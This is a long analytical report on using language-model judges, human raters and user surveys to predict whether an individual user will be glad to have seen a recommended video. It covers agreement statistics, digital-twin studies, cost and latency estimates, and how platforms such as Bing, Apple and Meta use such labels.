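Regret is one kind of later judgment, and one study tested how well a model can predict it. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and asked how much they regretted each of 1,445 social media sessions. They trained a model to predict, from phone data available before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. When the model was trained on the same person's other sessions, its average AUC was 0.73. For people it wasn't trained on, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Adding smartwatch data changed little.

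Even 0.73 may be too optimistic. The researchers randomly split each person's sessions between training and testing, so sessions from the same day could be in both. The most useful inputs included the day of the study and the total screen time on that day and the day before. The model's score may come partly from matching test sessions to days on which the person had already reported regrets, which would not help predict regrets on future days. The model reached an AUC of 0.70 for only five of the 21 people, and its inputs included nothing about the content they were about to see.

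The study suggests that a judge should know how long a user meant to stay and what time of day it is. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Regret was also higher at night, even after the researchers allowed for night sessions being longer. This supports asking whether a video is better for Leila than the likely alternative. An app could also ask her, when she opens it, how long she means to stay.

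A longer description of the user may not solve the problem of new users. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each, so that researchers can build "digital twins", language models that imitate particular individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of twins given this much information about each person. Across 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model given no personal information.

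A model can have a low average error without telling users apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that models often do this by staying close to the population average. Suppose 70% of users would be glad to have seen a certain video. A judge that predicts 0.7 for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.21, against 0.25 for always predicting 0.5, even though it gives the same prediction for users who would be glad and users who wouldn't.

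Such a judge would still be somewhat useful, because it could distinguish videos that most people value from videos that most people regret. Four of Leila's six subquestions are about the video itself, and good answers to those would improve many feeds. But the judge would give the statistics lesson the same score for Leila at 23:40 as for a student with an exam in the morning. To find out whether the judge has learned anything about individual users, a platform should check how much better it predicts each user's verdicts than the video's average verdict does.

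The judge should be tested separately on kinds of content it wasn't trained on. If it learns from health videos that people regret sensational titles, it may wrongly mark down comedy sketches whose titles are part of the joke. A random test set would hardly reveal this error because it would contain the same mixture of content as the training data. A platform could instead leave all comedy out of the training data and test the judge on it, or train on verdicts up to March and test on videos from April. It should also leave some users out of the training data entirely and test the judge on them.

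Ought wanted models that recognize unfamiliar cases and respond cautiously, for example by asking a person for guidance. A feed could instead give an unfamiliar video a neutral score and send it for slow judgment later. For new users, it can start from the average verdict on a video and move towards a personal prediction as their own verdicts come in:

score = (n × personal prediction + k × average verdict)/(n + k)

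Here n is the number of considered verdicts the user has given, and k sets how quickly the personal prediction gains weight in the score. If k is 20, the personal prediction counts for 20% of the score after five verdicts and 75% after sixty. At one considered verdict a week, Leila would need more than a year to give sixty.

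## How far do raters agree with each other and with the user?

Paid raters could give thousands of verdicts in the time Leila takes to give sixty, so a platform would be tempted to train the distilled judge mostly on the raters' verdicts. It would first need to know how often raters agree with each other and how often they agree with Leila.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Suppose two raters each call 70 of 100 recommended videos good for the user, and their verdicts match on 80. If they had assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions, both would say "good" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would say "bad" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would match on about 58 videos.

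Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If both raters approve 90% of the videos and match on 80%, κ falls slightly below zero, because chance would produce 82% agreement. Two such raters never reject the same video, so their verdicts don't help find the bad ones.

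Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others:

α = 1 − observed disagreement/expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. On a five-star scale, researchers usually square the differences, so 5 against 4 counts as 1 and 5 against 1 counts as 16. Suppose two raters give the same number of stars to half of the videos and differ by one star on the rest. Their average squared difference is 0.5. If the average squared difference between two random ratings is 2, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, even though the raters' raw agreement is only 50%.

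How high either statistic needs to be depends on what it is used for. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the majority of human judges on suggested improvements to app and website interfaces. By convention that is "moderate", but human experts reached only 0.724 with each other, so the paper treats 0.724 as the ceiling and credits the model with 67% of human agreement. This is slightly generous, because a majority vote is steadier than one expert's opinion and therefore easier to match. Human agreement is still a sensible benchmark for interfaces, which experts judge on behalf of users in general, but much less so for a question about one person.

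### Why raters disagree

Suppose four raters judge whether the statistics video is good for Leila at 23:40. The first approves it because he didn't notice the time. The second approves it because nobody told her that Leila has to get up at six. The third knows both facts but still approves it because he thinks a good lesson is worth losing some sleep. The fourth rejects it, and disagrees with the first because he was careless, with the second because she lacked information, and with the third because their values differ.

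*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" if raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement caused by missing information fits neither label well. The rater who didn't know about the early start did her job properly, but she would change her verdict if she were told about it.

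| Cause | More raters | Subquestions | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Random slips cancel out | Help if each part is easier to check | Others point out what someone overlooked |
| Missing information | No help if everyone lacks the same fact | Help if one of them asks for the fact and somebody can find it | Helps if one rater knows the fact |
| Different values | Only measure the split more precisely | Show where the raters part ways | May persuade some, or wear them down |

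If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if 70% of people would call the video good for Leila and she wouldn't, asking 500 raters instead of five only gives a better estimate of the 70%.

A platform could filter out careless raters by removing those who often disagree with the majority, but this would also remove people with unusual values. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to filter out noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. Its model recovered the right answers better than traditional methods did, though on synthetic data. Because the model relies on groups, it may still filter out the labels of someone whose priorities are unusual for every group she belongs to.

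Subquestions help most when raters are missing information, though errors in the answers can add up when the platform combines them. A rater who has to name the likely alternative will at least look for Leila's bedtime. If two raters disagree about how much sleep matters, subquestions won't settle it, but they can show that the raters agree on five answers and differ only on the sixth, so the platform can ask Leila that question.

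### What discussion can settle

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired crowd workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a live chat. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place, under rules that are easy to misapply. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't count as living in her city. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when they only read another worker's counterargument. In a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, accuracy among 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

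Both tasks had right answers, and the transcripts suggest that workers were mostly correcting mistakes. When workers changed their answers about where somebody had lived, an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases, and they had learned something about the rules in 18%. A discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument and reconsidering.

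In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) added a more subjective task, deciding whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. They recruited 316 workers and formed groups of three with one dissenter each. After two rounds of discussion, each worker could choose either label or call the case irresolvable. Groups were less likely to agree if their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, fuzzy definitions or contradictory evidence.

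This is only weak evidence that discussion removes errors more easily than differences in values. The workers named the causes after the discussion, so those who had failed to agree may have been more inclined to call the case subjective. The sarcasm cases were also slightly easier to resolve than the factual ones, though the difference was not significant.

Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that people judged better, either. Groups were more likely to agree when some members wrote much more than others, which could mean that one talkative person swayed the rest. The researchers had also offered a bonus for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer, which gave workers a reason to agree. A platform that paid raters for agreeing about Leila would give them the same reason, and it would have no correct answer to check their judgment against.

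In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) try to find the cause of uncertainty before choosing a remedy. They measure how unsure each person is and how much people disagree. If individuals are unsure, the item gets more context. If they are confident but disagree, some of them deliberate and write new guidelines. Chen and Zhang tested this on judgments of word-pair similarity and online comment toxicity. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. For the most disputed tenth, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

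Most of the disagreement therefore remained. Adding context to every item even increased disagreement slightly, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Better-informed people may become surer of opposing views. For example, if every rater knew about Leila's early start, some might reject the video at once and others might decide that she is old enough to choose.

### Predicting each rater separately

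A model can learn who holds which view, so disagreement doesn't have to be removed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. Even when the scale was reduced to "toxic" and "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. Classifiers are usually trained on the majority's label or the average, so their output follows the largest group.

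Gordon and colleagues built a model to predict how particular people would rate comments. It combines a language model, which processes the comment's text, with the kind of model that recommenders use to learn individual tastes. On 5,000 comments that were new to the model, its average error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given people's gender, race, politics and other group memberships, but not their identities, had an error of 0.81, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

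To judge a comment, a moderator fills 12 seats on a "jury" by specifying what kinds of people should sit on it. The model predicts how each juror would rate the comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. In a test with 18 moderators of online communities, their juries reversed 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. Non-White people's share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the people who had labelled the dataset. With this method, somebody has to choose openly whose opinions should count, instead of leaving that to whoever happened to label the data.

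The jury for Leila's feed should consist of Leila alone. The study gives some reason to hope this can work, because most people in the dataset had rated only about 20 comments each. But the researchers tested the model only on people who were also in its training data. Some of the improvement may also come from learning that certain people give higher ratings overall. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding one constant per person made predictions far more accurate. Such a constant would improve predictions of Leila's ratings without changing the order of her feed, since it raises or lowers the predicted rating of every video equally.

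### The user's own view as the standard

Raters can agree with each other and still misjudge the user. If a platform told its raters that no video is good for anybody after 23:00, their raw agreement on late-night videos would reach 100%, but they would all be wrong about a nurse who has just come off a late shift. Detailed guidelines for paid evaluators, such as those YouTube employs, can produce similar uniformity. Agreement is a reasonable goal for questions about the video, such as whether its claims are accurate. For questions about Leila, the standard is her own considered view, and the only rater who matches it may be one who disagrees with all the others.

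But Leila doesn't always agree with herself. Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later, and it limits how well anybody can predict her. Suppose she has a 90% chance of calling a certain video good each time the app asks, depending on her mood. Two of her answers then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts "good" is right 90% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing her mood. The limit on accuracy is therefore somewhat higher than her self-consistency. Correlations have a similar limit. In the earlier example, her next-morning verdicts had a reliability of 0.64, so no prediction based on her stable views could correlate with them at more than 0.8.

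*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently people answered survey questions and how well a model predicted their answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then took surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers removed the questions to be predicted from the material the model saw, then had it answer as each person would. They used GPT-4o first and Claude Opus 5.5 later. The table gives the later results for 150 questions.

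| Source of the predicted answer | Match with the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same material and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

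Claude's accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for people's own consistency. Claude covered about two-thirds of the distance between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points). This is more informative than dividing 72.8 by 79.5 to get 92%, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on that scale. The full interview may not be necessary. After the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy from the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

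These results are much better than those in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, where simulated people's answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average. Park and colleagues repeated several of that paper's tests. A model given only demographic facts failed in the way the critics describe. Its answers matched those of a model told nothing about the person 75% of the time, and the person's own answers only 61% of the time. A model given the interview and surveys matched the person's own answers 73% of the time and the uninformed model's 64% of the time, so it was matching individuals. The interview and surveys also roughly halved seven of eight statistical distortions, including the tendency to make people's answers too similar, but eliminated none of them.

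Some of this success probably depends on the questions asked. The researchers found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. A person's life story would seldom reveal whether they'd be glad to have watched a particular video. The model also did badly on games with real money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data beforehand.

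A platform would have to measure self-consistency for its own question, and the result would depend on how long it waits before asking again. On 108 of 131 questions, Park's participants were more consistent over two weeks than General Social Survey respondents were over two years. If the app asks Leila again after an hour, she may just repeat the answer she remembers, but after a year she may have finished her statistics course and no longer need the lesson. High consistency also wouldn't prove that she had thought carefully about her verdicts, because people can give the same hasty answer twice.

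### Language-model judges and individual users

Researchers don't always compare language-model judges of personalized content with the users themselves. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students read a user's profile and chose the more personalized and useful of two responses. Across 419 judgments, a language model agreed with the students' majority 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. But the model and the students worked from the same profile, so they could agree on which response suited it even if the profile misdescribed the user.

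By contrast, the language models that Balepur and colleagues tested against the profile owners did no better than always answering "liked". The difference between the two studies shows that agreement with strangers can't replace asking the user. It doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in moving from strangers to the user, because Balepur and colleagues' test used research reports and was deliberately hard. The same caution applies to the *RecGPT Technical Report*, which measures its judge against expert annotators. Before training on human judgments, the judge's accuracy ranged from 87% on predicted item tags to 57% on explanations of recommendations.

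In Spotify's podcast study, Fabbri and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgments with listeners' own ratings. The AUC was about 0.64 whether the model used a written profile of the listener or the full listening history. When choosing between two lists, the model agreed with the listener in 31 of 47 cases using the profile and 29 using the full history. It also declared too few ties, one compared with the listeners' eight. Listeners mostly found their profiles a reasonable summary, but were more divided on whether the profiles captured their deeper interests.

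The researchers report that the model and the listeners agreed on 75% of episodes. If that figure covers both approvals and rejections, and the AUC comes from the model's yes-or-no verdicts, the listeners must have approved about 72% of the episodes. A judge that approved every episode would then have agreed with them almost as often as the model did, and the model's kappa would be only about 0.3.

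The study also can't show whether the model matched individual listeners or only picked out episodes that most people like. The 277 ratings covered 227 episodes, so at least 177 episodes had only one rating, and the researchers had no meaningful average to compare with the model's verdict. The ratings were only first impressions.

Later systems try to make such judges stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) describes a judge told to reject items by default, because language models tend to approve too much. This should reduce false approvals but may reject more good items, and it adds no information about the user. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports that Spotify calibrates its newer judges using reviews by its own employees. The reviews revealed episodes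 in the wrong language and episodes that people had already heard, which reviewers can spot without knowing the user personally.

A larger test is easy to design if users have already rated many items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) has a language model learn about users from 80% of the ratings in a dataset and judge the items in the remaining 20%. The researchers then measure how far the model's judgments are from the users' ratings, and whether both would rank competing recommenders in the same order. A model could rank the recommenders well using only average taste, because a recommender that picks better items for most people will also score higher by that standard.

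A platform could test whether its judge uses what is specific to Leila by having it predict her verdicts twice, once with her profile and once with a stranger's. If the predictions were equally accurate, the judge would not be using the information about her. The platform could also compare the judge's accuracy with the two benchmarks from Park's study. Suppose the majority verdict on each video matches users' own verdicts 65% of the time, users match their own earlier verdicts 80% of the time a month later, and the judge matches users' verdicts 70% of the time. The judge has then closed a third of the gap between the two benchmarks.

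## What would amplified judgments cost, and how late would they arrive?

A judge would need to learn from many amplified judgments to close much of that gap. Suppose the app needs them for 100,000 user-video pairs, such as Leila and the statistics lesson at 23:40, with answers to the same six subquestions for each pair. Every input to the estimates below is an assumption except the companies' list prices, so a platform should substitute its own figures.

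### Human answers

If a rater takes two minutes per subquestion and costs $20 an hour, answering six subquestions for each of 100,000 pairs would take 20,000 hours and cost $400,000.

The app can reuse the four answers about the video for every viewer. For N pairs, M different videos, t hours per answer and an hourly wage of w:

cost without reuse = 6N × t × w

cost with reuse = (4M + 2N) × t × w

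If the 100,000 pairs involve only 5,000 videos, reusing answers cuts the number needed from 600,000 to 220,000. The work then takes about 7,300 hours and costs $147,000. Reuse saves less when videos seldom recur, so with 50,000 videos, each in two pairs, the total would be $267,000. More reuse wouldn't lower the $147,000 much, because the two questions about the viewer take up 91% of the hours.

Two minutes is too short to watch a 25-minute video, though. If one rater watches each of the 5,000 videos in full before answering, that adds $42,000. Rewatching the video for every pair would add $833,000, so reuse matters most for long items. The estimate also leaves out paying someone to read the six answers and give an overall verdict, which would add another $33,000 at a minute per pair.

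### Language-model answers

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. On 27 September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. GPT-6 Sol cost 20 times as much and GPT-6 Astra 100 times as much. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at the same prices as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Both companies charge half price for batches of work that can wait.

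Most of the cost comes from the text the model reads. If the presenter speaks 150 words a minute, the transcript is about 5,000 tokens long. Leila's profile is assumed to take 1,500 tokens, the instructions 500 and each answer 300. The table shows the cost for all 100,000 pairs, without the batch discount.

| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
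| Six calls per pair, each reading everything | 4,200 million | 180 million | $510 | $10,200 | $51,000 |
| Answers about the video reused | 1,510 million | 66 million | $184 | $3,680 | $18,400 |
| Same, but calls about the viewer read those answers instead of the transcript | 750 million | 66 million | $108 | $2,160 | $10,800 |

With answers about the video reused, Astra costs about an eighth as much as human raters, and Luna about one eight-hundredth.

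Long reasoning and web searches could raise these totals a lot. Models that reason at length before answering write far more than 300 tokens, and the platform pays for the reasoning too. At 3,000 tokens per call, Luna's cost rises from $108 to $405. Checking facts also requires searches, for which OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand. One search for each of a video's twelve claims would cost $600 for 5,000 videos, more than Luna's reading and writing combined. Without reuse, the searches alone would cost $12,000.

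Prices like these soon go out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Two months later, its successor cost half as much per token read and less than half as much per token written.

### When the model has to watch the video

A transcript leaves out the charts in a statistics lesson and the faces of accused doctors, but a model needs many more tokens to watch a video than to read its transcript. According to Google's *Media resolution*, its recent Gemini models use 70 tokens per video frame and 25 per second of sound. By default they sample one frame per second, so Leila's video takes 142,500 tokens, more than 28 times as many as the transcript. Google recommends a higher resolution for reading dense on-screen text, which would raise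 the total to 457,500. A two-hour recording takes 684,000 tokens even at the default setting.

On 15 August 2026, Google listed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 per million tokens read. The table covers reading the videos only.

| Procedure | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch again for all six questions about every pair | 85.5 billion | $25,650 |
| Watch once for each question about each video | 2.85 billion | $855 |
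| Watch each video once and answer from a written description | 0.71 billion | $214 |

The last procedure is the cheapest, but its answers can't reflect anything the description leaves out. A budget can also change quickly. On the same price list, Gemini 3.7 Flash cost 2.5 times as much per token as Flash-Lite, and its price was due to double on 1 January 2027.

With Google's newer "agentic" mode, the model moves along the timeline and loads only the parts of the transcript, pictures and sound that it needs (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports a reduction of up to 88%, which would bring Leila's video down to about 17,000 tokens. This suits checking whether one claim is correct better than it suits the question about provocation, because a model that skips through the video could miss the two angry minutes at the start.

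If a platform needs only the words spoken in its videos but has no captions, it must also pay for transcripts. At OpenAI's price of $0.0045 a minute, transcribing 5,000 videos of this length costs about $560, five times as much as having Luna answer the questions.

### Why the slow stages have to run offline

A ranker has to score hundreds of candidates in a fraction of a second, which a small model can do. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) reports that the model serving search results on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, answers 95% of requests within about 20 milliseconds. A chain of calls to a large language model takes seconds or minutes, because the questions about Leila can't be asked until the questions about the video are answered.

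Human raters are slower still. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that at Microsoft's search engine Bing, ordinary crowd workers returned labels within hours, while employees and the best crowd workers took hours to days. GPT-4 took minutes to hours. Leila's own considered verdict arrives the next morning at the earliest, and perhaps weeks later.

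Live answers would cost too much even if people would wait for them. Suppose 10 million people open the app ten times a day, and each time the app asks Luna the two questions about the viewer for each of 500 shortlisted videos. That makes 100 billion calls a day, costing $47 million. Preparing a list of 100 videos for each person overnight would cost about $940,000 a night, and the app would have to predict when each person would watch. Answering the questions once for 100,000 pairs would cost about $108, plus the cost of training a distilled judge on the answers.

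The platform could still have a language model answer all four questions about a video within minutes of the upload, before anybody sees it, and store the answers for the ranker. Whether the video is better for Leila than sleep depends on when she opens the app, so only the distilled judge can answer that in time.

Delay does the most harm to items with short lives. Suppose the number of new views an item gets halves every h hours. Then after a delay of d hours:

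share of views still to come = 0.5^(d/h)

The table assumes that views of a news story halve every six hours and views of a lesson every 90 days.

| Source of the judgment | Assumed delay | News story: views still to come | Lesson: views still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled judge | 20 milliseconds | 100% | 100% |
| Chain of model calls | 5 minutes | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Human raters | 8 hours | 40% | Nearly 100% |
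| User, the next day | 24 hours | 6% | 99% |
| User, a month later | 30 days | 0% | 79% |

A reader's verdict on yesterday's news story comes too late to help rank that story. It can still be used to train the judge on what kinds of news she is glad to have read, and the judge can apply that training to a story published a minute ago. This works less well when the news is about something new. A judge trained on data up to March has no information about an epidemic that starts in April, so it may rate an article promoting a false cure as reliable because it looks like sober medical reporting.

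Stored answers can also become outdated. A report of an explosion may match everything known at nine o'clock and be wrong by noon. The app should give each stored answer an expiry time, perhaps an hour for an answer about whether breaking news is accurate and a year for one about what a statistics lesson teaches.

### Ways to spend less

The app can reuse what it knows about users as well as about videos. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* describes a judge that condenses a user's history into a short profile, then reads only the profile when it scores an item. Suppose the 100,000 pairs involve 10,000 users, each with a history of 50,000 tokens. Having Luna read the history in every call about a user costs $1,000, while having it read each history once to write a profile costs $50. In the Spotify study, Fabbri and colleagues found that their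 judge caught 66% of the episodes that clearly didn't suit the listener, whether it read a profile or the full history, so the shorter text need not make the judge worse.

Another way to save is to label only the pairs likely to improve the judge's predictions. If the judge gives Leila a 95% chance of being glad she saw a video, her verdict will probably confirm the prediction. A label for a pair at 50% may be more useful, depending on the reason for that figure. It would help if the judge was trained on few similar videos. But if Leila is ambivalent about such videos, the judge would still predict 50% after many more labels.

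To tell these cases apart, a platform could train five judges on different random samples of its data. If all five predict about 50%, more labels are unlikely to help. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, the judges lack data and a label is worth buying. The platform should also consider how many people will see an item, since a mistake does more damage on a video that will reach a million feeds than on one that ten people will watch.

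Checking only the items the judge is uncertain about would miss those it confidently overrates, so part of the budget should go to checking top-ranked items. Another part should go to a random sample, because a judge's error rate on the hardest cases is a poor guide to its overall error rate.

People can then concentrate on the hard questions. Suppose Luna answers all 220,000 and raters redo the 5% on which its repeated answers vary most. The raters' work would take 367 hours and cost about $7,300, a twentieth of the cost of having people answer everything. This would still miss some mistakes on questions where Luna's answers vary little. Bing's engineers guard against such mistakes by having trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent labels every week. Relabelling a random 1% in this example would add about $1,500.

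Once language models do most of the answering, the users' own verdicts are the largest cost. If the app pays people $20 an hour and each verdict takes five minutes, 10,000 verdicts cost about $16,700, over 150 times what Luna costs for the subquestions. The verdicts also take the longest to arrive, and switching to a cheaper model would not shorten that delay.

### How companies already use language-model labels

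For decades, search companies have trained and tested their systems on relevance labels, of which Google's "Needs Met" ratings are one example. In 2023 work at Bing, Thomas and colleagues compared several kinds of labeller with real searchers, who had marked results as good, neutral or bad for their own searches. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers at a twentieth of the cost. Employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd and cost eight times as much. Microsoft had been using language models, alongside expert labellers, for most of its offline measurements of search quality since late 2022.

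This is encouraging because the standard was the searcher's own opinion. But a searcher has typed in what she wants, and the searchers who labelled results did so during or soon after the search, without a night to think about it.

The same paper has some evidence on subquestions. Using a public collection of searches and documents, the researchers asked GPT-4 to score how well a page matched the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it was before giving an overall score. This raised its agreement with expert assessors by 0.21 in kappa, averaged over different versions of the prompt. The model gave all the scores in one call, so it read the page only once and the extra questions cost almost nothing. Asking the model to imitate five raters in one call lowered kappa by 0.13. Among 42 paraphrases of the best prompt, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, so a platform should test several wordings against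 its users' verdicts before it pays for a large batch.

Pinterest uses labels from a small model to measure search quality in experiments. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that these labels match human ones exactly in 73.7% of cases and come within one point in 91.7%. A larger model, Llama-3-8B, was slightly more accurate but took six times as long and cost six times as much, so the engineers chose the small one.

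Apple has gone further and trained a ranker on them. It had plenty of clicks and downloads from App Store searches but few expert judgments of whether an app matched the search (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Search Relevance*). It trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the expert judgments and used it to label millions more pairs of searches and apps. The model scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while a model ten times its size without that training scored 0.38. A company can therefore label cheaply with a small model if it first pays for enough human judgments to train it.

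The engineers then added the new labels to the ranker's training data. The same search and app could appear twice, once with a label based on clicks and downloads and once with a relevance label. The engineers balanced the two goals by changing the mix of labels. A platform could add amplified judgments to its training data in the same way. In a worldwide experiment, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%. Christakopoulou and colleagues call this significant for a mature ranker, though it doesn't show that people were glad of the apps a month later. The largest gains were on rare searches, where the App Store has little behaviour to learn from. By analogy, amplified judgments might help most with new videos that few people have watched.

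Xiaohongshu's fast model learned in a similar way. A large model labelled millions of pairs of searches and posts, and the engineers used only its final scores, not its reasoning, to train a model with 0.1 billion parameters. When they tried the smaller model on 5% of the traffic, both of their business metrics improved by less than 1%. They saw considerable room for better distillation.

Scores from a language model can carry more information than a record of what people did. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a ranker that matches people to jobs. After further training on graded scores from Gemini, the ranker rejected unsuitable candidates better than it had when trained only on past yes-or-no labels, but it missed slightly more suitable ones. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a feed, which has plenty of good videos to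 choose from and room for only a few.

Netflix uses language-model judges to check the explanations that accompany its recommendations. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the company compared showing checked explanations with showing none, in a five-week test on tens of millions of members. The share of sessions in which members found something to play was 0.3% higher with the explanations. No group saw unchecked explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the judges contributed.

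*S-GRec* (2026) points out that a language model's judgments can be noisy and can conflict with business rewards, and that simply adding the two together can make training unstable. Its solution takes into account how consistent the signals are and aims to preserve the business goals. Considered judgments are most useful when they contradict engagement, so a method that gave them less weight whenever they disagreed with clicks would discount many of the ones the platform most needs.

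## What do surveys and paid rating panels already achieve on large platforms?

Many platforms already rank content partly by what people say about it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop where 18 specialists from seven major platforms and several research institutions compared their experience. Five of the seven platforms surveyed users about individual items. The answers are quick reactions rather than considered judgments, but they come from the users themselves and cost far less than an hour of a rater's time.

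### From a few answers to a score for every video

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys on Reels, its feed of short videos. The app asks users in a random share of viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Thousands of users a day answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert each answer to a yes or a no to reduce noise, then train a small model to predict it.

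The small model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions of how the user will react to each video. It therefore mostly has to learn how those reactions relate to a good survey answer, which takes far fewer examples than learning people's tastes from scratch. It can estimate the probability of a good answer for every candidate video, whether or not anyone has answered a survey about it. Meta adds this probability to the formula that sets the final order. It also uses the small model's predictions to train the system that draws up the shortlist, so the survey influences which videos the ranker scores.

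Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Meta researchers, give the arithmetic for a similar system that uses a different survey question. If p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer:

final score = base score + boost − penalty

boost = α if p is above 0.76, otherwise 0

penalty = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, otherwise 0

The platform chooses α and β. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.8 gains 0.05, one with a p of 0.2 loses 0.09, and one with a p of 0.5 keeps its score. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the boosted videos would deserve the boost. They accepted 60% for demotions, so about 40% of demoted videos don't deserve to lose points. The penalty is small for videos just below the lower threshold, which limits the damage from these mistakes.

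The predictions can be weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, though some did better. If predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the video with the higher prediction gets the better answer in about 56% of random pairs. A ranker can still benefit from such weak predictions because it chooses from many candidates. The video with the highest prediction out of 1,000 would on average get an answer about 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users and some kinds of content than for others, so they might need extra surveys on the content it predicts badly.

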